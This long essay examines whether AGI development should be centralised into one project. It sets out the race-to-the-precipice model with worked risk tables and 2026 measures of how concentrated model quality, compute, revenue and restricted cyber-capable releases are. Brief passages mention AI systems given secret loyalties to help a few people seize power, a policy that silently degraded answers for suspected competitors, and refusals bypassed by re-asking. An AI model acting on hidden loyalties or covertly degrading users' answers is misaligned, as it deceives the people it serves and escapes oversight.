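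William MacAskill, another philosopher, sets out a detailed plan for an international project, including a draft treaty, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He bases it on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree to get the project's approval before training any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOPs, about 1,700 times Chinchilla's training compute.

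Under this plan, the US would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The US could therefore block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one. Half the data centres would be outside the US, every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. MacAskill thinks the US might accept these limits in return for shared costs and a secure supply of chips. He has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what people intend.

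Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a more limited proposal that would centralise only pre-training. One project would pre-train the largest models and test their safety, then share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The project couldn't sell services itself, so it would have less money and influence than a full monopoly. This plan has become less practical as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning, because companies could keep racing at that later stage.

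Bostrom would rather leave AGI to private companies regulated by their home governments. Investors from any country, including rivals, could buy shares, and the government would promise not to seize the companies. He trusts property law more than a new institution designed for AGI because courts, owners and officials have long experience with it. He is neutral on whether there should be one company or several. Private ownership could still lead to a single project if the US government held back the chosen company's competitors and let it buy them.

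Bostrom also argues that his plan would be fairer to the rest of the world than nationalisation. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, would be 0.96. He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Control, however, could be more concentrated than wealth. In his illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each. If these made up 1 percent of all shares and the rest carried one vote each, the owners of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom wants votes spread widely too, but selling shares to the whole world wouldn't ensure that.

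### What governments have done

In mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no government running a frontier AGI project. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for research using AI. The mission is meant to speed up science, and the participating AI companies remain competitors.

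In October 2026 Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment itself doesn't merge any laboratories, and the companies that signed the voluntary White House accord a few days earlier stayed separate. The government could gain a great deal of control without a merger. Bostrom points to defence contractors, which stay private while the government buys most of their output, vets their staff, restricts their exports and can make them put its orders first.

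### The race model

Davidson and Hadshar examined what would happen if a single project did all western (mostly American) AGI development. They expected it to improve safety only modestly. A single project could reduce racing between companies, which may lead them to neglect safety, but teams inside one project can also race, and regulation could slow several companies at once. Competing companies also have some reasons to improve safety, such as wanting to look more responsible or to find faults in one another's systems.

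In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build AI mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

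A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions, because precautions can change a team's score by at most 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then face the same choice, and the question is which safety level they would have no reason to change. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so it gains εes/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more likely to fail in that case, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

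s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and e = μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's. A weak team seldom wins, so it gives up little by taking risks. In equilibrium it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

In the two-team example, the winner's safety level is x/2, where x is its capability. The more capable team wins, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety level averages 1/3 and the risk rises to 67 percent.

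If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's advantage, Δ, determines how careful the leader can be. When the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stops trying to overtake when these are equal, at s = Δ/e. The gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/3, so at e = 1 the risk is again 67 percent.

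The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other races.

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

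In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the risk, and reducing enmity between them always lowers it. But when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, five teams can be slightly safer than two, because only weak teams gamble with safety and the best of five is seldom weak. Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because they can't tell that they are behind or that a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also destroy the trust teams need to agree on anything safer.

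### Which assumptions drive the result

In this model, a team with no rivals chooses complete safety, and the risk disappears. This assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by slowing down. Suppose instead that even the most careful team's AI fails 30 percent of the time. The teams' choices stay the same, because the extra failures reduce all their payoffs by the same proportion. The risk rises from zero to 30 percent for a single team, and from 50 to 65 percent for two teams that know nothing. Merging still lowers the risk, but so would safety research that reduces the 30 percent failure rate, with or without a merger.

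A western merger would also leave at least one Chinese competitor. When teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so going from six teams to two lowers the risk only if enmity less than triples. With μ = 1, six companies with an enmity of 0.3 have a 44 percent risk, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 have a 50 percent risk. Nobody has measured the enmity between these teams, but a merger meant to beat China could easily raise it.

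The foreign shareholders Bostrom proposes would lower enmity between competitors. If each of two competitors valued the other's success at a fifth of its own, enmity, e, would fall from 1 to 0.8 and the risk from 50 to 38 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study promises by AI companies to share enormous profits. Such arrangements would do much less to reduce enmity in a race for military advantage, because dividends don't make a country safer.

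The risk also depends on who suffers the disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the team that skipped precautions does. If Armstrong and colleagues had assumed this, a losing team would still get 1 − e when the winner's AI failed, and teams that knew nothing would choose s = 1 − e + μ/n. With five teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk would be 30 percent instead of 60, because teams can be more careful when a reckless rival's win hurts them less.

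The assumption that safety work always slows development is just as important. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also makes it, describing the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone cuts alignment work to the minimum. A commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race* objected that teams need some safety just to make their systems useful. If precautions up to s = 0.4 did not slow development, five teams with e = μ = 1 and no information would choose 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the risk would fall from 80 to 60 percent. The objection applies to failures that users notice, but much less to a system that behaves well in everyday use and badly on rare, more important occasions.

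Real companies can also change course during a race, whereas these teams choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the companies' research creates a shared danger, and each company sees the others' internal capabilities only after a delay. The older model is useful for showing that a merger's effect depends on enmity as much as on the number of teams, but its percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

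### The American lead over China

A country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down at a dangerous moment. In the race model, when everyone knows all capabilities and e = 1, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the risk from 70 to 40 percent. A merger could increase the American lead by pooling compute. If pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, combining five equal budgets gives the same increase as about 14 months of growth.

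Davidson and Hadshar doubted that the lead would grow this much. China might centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently than the US, or try to slow the US by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. An American project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies. If politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause even with a comfortable lead.

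Some commenters thought centralising would slow progress a great deal. One cited nuclear fusion, arguing that supporters of large tokamaks (doughnut-shaped magnetic reactors) won most of the public money for decades and so stopped research on other designs. Another replied that fusion had been slow because it needed better magnets and electronics. Both explanations fit the recent boom in fusion start-ups, so the case is hard to judge. If a merger did slow AI down, people who want more time for safety research would count that in its favour. One author accepted this as reasonable but didn't want a delay that also made the project less competent.

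The case for including China in a single worldwide project is stronger in one way, because the US government can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones. Davidson and Hadshar thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to this, and much of the security benefit would disappear if both had access.

### Protecting the weights

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and probably more government help defending them. But it would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew much larger than today's companies combined, spies might have more ways in through its staff and buildings. Davidson and Hadshar thought a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

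A commenter replied with a calculation in which an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from one central project, or a 33 percent chance against each of three projects. With three projects, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. Three projects would match the central one only if each kept its risk below about 21 percent. This assumes the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all three projects relied on the same defences, the combined risk could be much closer to 33 percent.

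One author answered that the projects only have to be secure enough, and expected that the government could protect two to five of them to level 4, and maybe level 5, on RAND's security scale. Level 5 is meant to stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. If this expectation is right, most of the security argument for a merger disappears. But the authors said they weren't security experts and listed this among the ways they might be wrong.

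Another commenter criticised the comparison itself, arguing that a central project might reach a given capability sooner, so its security should be compared with that of separate companies when they reach the same capability, not on the same date. This is a good correction, but it doesn't remove the whole concern. If the US publicly decided to put its resources into AGI, China would learn how important the US thought AGI was, whatever the models could do at the time.

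### Whether the best or the worst project matters more

In the most forceful reply, a commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems, so that more projects mean more draws. If each of five projects has an independent 5 percent chance of creating a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. The commenter thought that attack is easier than defence, so a safe system built first might not protect anyone from a dangerous one built later. A single project could also stop to investigate a warning sign without fearing that a competitor would continue.

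Davidson answered that one good project might instead save the rest by finding and sharing a reliable way to align AI systems, or by producing experiments that convinced everyone that ordinary training was dangerous. He thought five projects, two of which had solved alignment, would be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

Whether one project's success is enough or every project must succeed matters far more than the exact probabilities. Suppose that each project independently has a 40 percent chance of building a safe AGI. With five projects, the chance of a good outcome is 92 percent if one success is enough, but 1 percent if all five must succeed. With a single project, it is 40 percent either way. In Nelson's fighter aircraft example, only the best design counted, because a bad prototype couldn't destroy the good one. Davidson thought that AI would resemble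 this for the next few years, but that the worst project might matter more once AI could design weapons able to end civilisation. On that view, separate research is useful early on, and the case for merging gets stronger as AI systems become more dangerous.

### Political power

Davidson and Hadshar object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company, and no western competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It also wouldn't need to sell its best systems to stay ahead, so everyone else might have to make do with much weaker ones. Since there is only one president and one set of senior officials, a single project would probably work more closely with the government than several companies would.

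In the extreme case, a few people could use the project to seize power. They might give its AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards their own interests, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect these biases. The Manhattan Project shows how weak democratic oversight can be in a secret programme. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

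Rules could reduce this danger by letting many companies adapt and resell the project's models, and by barring the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, wouldn't have to sell good products to survive. It would share its models only because policy required it to, and the government could change that policy. One commenter expected a single project to sell its models anyway, because it could charge monopoly prices. A co-author replied that it could sell weaker models at those prices and keep the strongest for itself.

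Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the same fear and favours a government project. If AI systems improved themselves very fast, the first AGI project might become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. Nobody designed company boards for that role, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore them, whereas several democratic governments could restrain one another. But the essay also says that a private company is the least likely developer to gain such power, because its government could take control of it. Bostrom would keep company and government separate for much the same reason, so that each could restrain the other.

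Some people argue that AGI development will end up in one project anyway, because training costs keep rising or because the leader will get too far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar disagree. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, a second project could still pay for itself. The government could also make the leader sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (which also counts better methods) of its best one. Counting only pre-training compute, a tenfold gap would still allow a lead of about 20 months at recent growth rates, which is long in a field where the leader has changed within weeks.

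Davidson and Hadshar concluded that centralising was probably bad, because they thought the danger from concentrated power outweighed the likely benefits. They were very unsure, and thought that how well a project was run mattered more than the number of projects. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably prefer putting almost any group in sole charge to a race that nobody survives. In a later reply, after hearing more arguments about racing, one of them still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

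## How concentrated frontier capability is in 2026

Davidson and Hadshar compared one AGI project with two and with six. The number of projects today depends on what one counts. Several companies can have models of similar quality while two of them earn most of the money. A company can build the best model on processors it rents from a competitor. Several companies can also have a capability that almost nobody outside them can use. So it makes sense to look separately at model quality, computing power, revenue and users, research staff, and permission to use the strongest systems.

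### Model quality

The capabilities index from Epoch AI puts models that took different tests on one scale. It assumes that a model with capability C gets a share

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

of a benchmark's questions right. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The researchers fit these numbers to results from more than 50 benchmarks at once and set GPT-5's score at 150. Capability on such a scale doesn't divide into shares as revenue does, but the scale shows who leads, by how much and for how long.

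GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. These models typically led for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Some of them replaced a model from the same company. Globaia, a data-visualisation group that uses the same index, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead passed from one developer to another.

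Some of the lead changes in these counts depend on tiny differences in score. In the edition of the index behind the count of 17, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, so OpenAI kept the lead in June. In another edition, Epoch AI gives them 161.7 and 162.5, which puts Anthropic ahead. The scores differ because the researchers recalculated them between editions.

Nine developers' best models in the first of those editions scored as follows.

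| Developer | Best model by June 2026 | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 |
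| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

Google, in third place, was 6.2 points behind first, and Alibaba, in fifth, was 8.1 points behind. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8.6 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so at that pace Google was about six months behind and Alibaba about eight. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level, and the other seven developers were as close to one another as Google was to OpenAI. The intervals are wide, though, and even those for first and fifth place overlap slightly.

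The models' ranking also depends on the skill tested. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra held the record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two equally on its own index. The best score has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page comparing that older model with later ones.

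### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. The lag was a little longer for Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April with a score of 151.4, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

The lag in cyber capabilities seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models from the first nine months of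 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the gap had narrowed.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may have widened again. By October, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber index in Epoch AI's listing, trailed by six to seven months. The tests differ, so this isn't proof, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

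Chinese developers build most of the leading open-weight models now that Meta has withheld the weights of Muse Spark. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to a January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That gap put them behind the leaders in June, but not far behind Google and Meta. Four Chinese developers had better models than xAI at the time, even though xAI had far more money.

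### Computing power and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts them in H100-equivalents, based on how many simple 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second compared with Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

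These companies are adding to their lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would together invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to a July Fortune report. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion, and Meta originally planned $115–135 billion. These totals include buildings and equipment for ordinary cloud services.

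The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

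The best data for frontier AI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025. The estimates include compute for research, training and answering users, on owned or rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
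| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

The index is about 2,220, the same as for 4.5 companies of equal size. That counts as highly concentrated, but compute is spread quite evenly among these five, since the lowest possible index for five companies is 2,000. If two companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab. On these figures, a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, which OpenAI's board proposed in 2023, would have added about 1,100 points.

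The index could be anywhere from about 2,060 to 2,810, depending on where the five values fall within their intervals. Either extreme is unlikely, because all five estimates would have to be wrong in a particular way at once. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, since neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips between its laboratory and its other businesses.

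The choice of market affects the index more than these errors do. The ownership figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the five developers used about 30 percent. If the rest went to many small users, the index for all AI compute would be only about 200. Epoch AI has concluded that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Counting the same world total by owner gives an index of about 1,230 to 1,380, since the two leading model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the compute they use. Owners can refuse to renew contracts, so developers that rent compute are less independent than their shares suggest.

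The five-company table leaves out China. One report in the Epoch AI list estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into the country by the end of 2025. The report estimates that this was about a third of China's total, implying a total of about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier in model quality than in computing power.

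### Revenue, users and research staff

Revenue is more concentrated than model quality. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Several of the Chinese companies give away the weights of their best models, which helps explain the difference.

But a large share of revenue hasn't made a company's position secure. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and Anthropic's at $5 billion that July. A year later OpenAI had reached about $40 billion, but Anthropic had passed $65 billion, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic has far fewer users but sells mainly to businesses, while many of OpenAI's roughly one billion users pay nothing.

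There is no comparable count of research staff for 2026. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of employees, but far fewer than Google DeepMind. Google's slump the following year suggests that headcount is a poor predictor of which lab will lead, especially when staff can leave so easily. Kan and colleagues partly blamed the slump on many departures from Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning teams.

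### Restricted release

Even a user with plenty of money can't always buy the strongest system. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, over 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. Organisations usually disclose a flaw when they have a fix for it, so defenders were probably using their head start, although we can't tell from the total which flaws the model found.

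OpenAI restricted certain functions instead of the whole model. On 1 September it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the critical level of cyber capability, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI began releasing Astra more widely two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company plans to widen access and loosen these limits through its Daybreak programme.

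By September, at least two companies had models with exceptional cyber skills. Someone counting developers would see competition, but a software company couldn't buy the full capability from either developer without that developer's approval.

The security reason for restricting access is to give defenders what AISI calls "preparation time", when they can use the closed model to repair software before attackers get an equally good open-weight model. The lag of four to seven months is useful but short. Developers of open-weight models can't provide this time themselves, because they can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own machines. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

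The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives both sides of the argument over open weights. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. This is a good reason to give hospitals' suppliers early access to the restricted models, but early access doesn't help an organisation that no developer has chosen to receive it.

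There is little sign so far that harm to the public has increased. Polls of American adults in June and September found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident, according to the Epoch AI listing. This could be because the restrictions worked, because the danger was smaller than developers feared, or because attackers concentrated on companies.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He objects to private companies deciding who may work with the best models, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the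 company was wrong to assume the decision was its to make. He also argues that safety depends on many people finding and correcting errors, which they can't do without access to the models.

The Anthropic policy was about competition, not cyberattacks, so it isn't evidence that the limits on Mythos or Astra were wrong. But it does show why users might distrust such limits. The same company sets the rules for safety and the rules for its rivals, and a user who gets a poor answer may not know which caused it. An outside body could decide who qualifies to use dangerous functions without making them available to everyone.

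Konwinski instead proposes a research commons, with public and philanthropic money, the newest models and enough compute to work at the frontier. He doesn't want unconditional openness, and he concedes that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. It would be most useful for research those companies neglect. It is harder to decide whether the commons should publish the weights of a model with strong cyber skills. If it shouldn't, it would have to restrict access too.

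### Why concentration might last

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra set out the main argument for lasting concentration in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Training a model costs a great deal before anyone uses it, while each extra answer costs little. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of users and c the cost of serving one user, the average cost is

F/q + c

If research and training cost $4 billion, a developer with a billion users has to recover $4 from each, while one with 50 million has to recover $80. A general model also spreads the fixed cost over many kinds of work, so a company with only one use for the model is at a disadvantage.

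Feedback from users could strengthen this effect, as it did for Cursor's autocomplete model. More users provide more data and money, which improve the model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards one company in this way, or that companies that own chips and cloud services could use them to favour their own models. They wrote when competition was fierce and were warning about what might follow.

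Fixed costs have grown greatly since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the Epoch AI listing, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But much of this kind of spending is not a fixed cost, because it grows with the number of users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve users.

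The market hasn't consolidated around one company either. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue and matched its model quality, even though ChatGPT had given OpenAI many more users. Feedback from a smaller group of programmers may have been more useful than feedback from a huge number of casual users.

### Copying, falling prices and new laboratories

A follower doesn't have to pay for everything the leader did. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a rival that learns which experiments worked can avoid much of the cost. It can also train on the leader's outputs, the same method DeepSeek used to train smaller models to imitate its own R1 model. Imitation is probably better for catching up than for overtaking, because the outputs only demonstrate what the leader's model can already do.

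The savings in compute can be very large. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4 Pro, released nine months later. DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher, at 149.7 against 147.1, with about one fiftieth of the compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is five times too high, DeepSeek used only about a tenth as much. Better methods, more efficient data and imitation could all have contributed.

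Competition has also lowered prices. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. Among closed models, Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40 percent of the cost. Low prices make it harder for a leader to recover its training costs. They also hurt smaller developers, which have fewer other businesses to fund the next model.

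Researchers who leave the large companies can start competitors. The best example is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI. Later founders have raised far more money at the start.

| New laboratory | Founders came from | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI and others | $3 billion by April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion by July 2025 |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $2 billion in October 2025 |
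| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Meta | $1.03 billion |

These sums total about $9.1 billion, slightly less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Some of the labs may have raised more since, but they are still better able to test ideas left out of the flagship projects than to train flagship models of their own. Several depend on the large companies for money or chips, as Discovery Loop does on Google.

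The new laboratories also lose people. Two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025. Kan and colleagues thought Google might hire a laboratory's entire team to rebuild its own. Some of these start-ups could therefore end in licence-and-hire deals that return their founders to a flagship project.

### Automated research

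AI systems that do AI research could widen the leader's advantage in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. In the simplest case, two companies follow the same path, with one four months behind. If automation makes each company's progress depend only on how good its current model is, the follower will reach every level four months after the leader, however fast they both go. But if the pace of progress triples, those four months will contain as much progress as a year does today. That larger gap in capability would matter for security and for any company trying to win customers.

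The lag itself grows only if the leader gets something that the follower can't. Compute is the likeliest candidate. Suppose that writing code takes half of a research project's time and that waiting for experiments takes the other half. If agents write code ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

Even instant coding would only double the speed of AI research. Beyond that point, companies with more processors can run more experiments, so automation could favour them.

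There is good evidence that the automation of AI research has begun. According to the Epoch AI listing, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about once a month. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much they benefit, and Anthropic's figure relies on ratings by its own models.

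Other evidence from 2026 suggests that people still do the hardest part. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of its results. Two cases are thin evidence, and better models might overcome the weakness in judgement they show.

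Automation has not clearly accelerated the frontier yet either. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose by 11 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and by at most 12 more by late 2026. Part of the second rise comes from recalculation, since Epoch AI now scores Claude Opus 4.5 at 152, up from 149.6 in the June table. Followers are using the same methods, and Kavukcuoglu credited those methods with Google's recent acceleration.

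Followers can keep up partly because the leaders sell their best models. A rival can use a strong coding agent for its own research or learn from the agent's outputs. A company that kept its best model for internal use would deny rivals both options, and a public ranking might not show its lead. Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician is listed in the Epoch AI table without a score.

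## What outsiders can see and check when work moves into one internal project

A company that keeps its best model for internal use hides it from regulators and independent researchers as well as from competitors. Merging projects could make such models easier or harder to check. Skilled inspectors are scarce, so if there were fewer projects, each could get a larger inspection team. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals. A single project would have no domestic rivals, so it might let inspectors see more.

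The opposite argument is that each merger leaves outsiders with fewer sources, because they learn about one developer partly from the others. Rival laboratories publish methods and test each other's models, and a researcher who leaves one company to speak freely can find work at another. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions. But aviation also supports the other argument, since two companies build most of the world's large airliners and flying is still very safe, partly because accident investigators have a legal right to examine the wreckage and records.

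### Google's publication rules and a late model card

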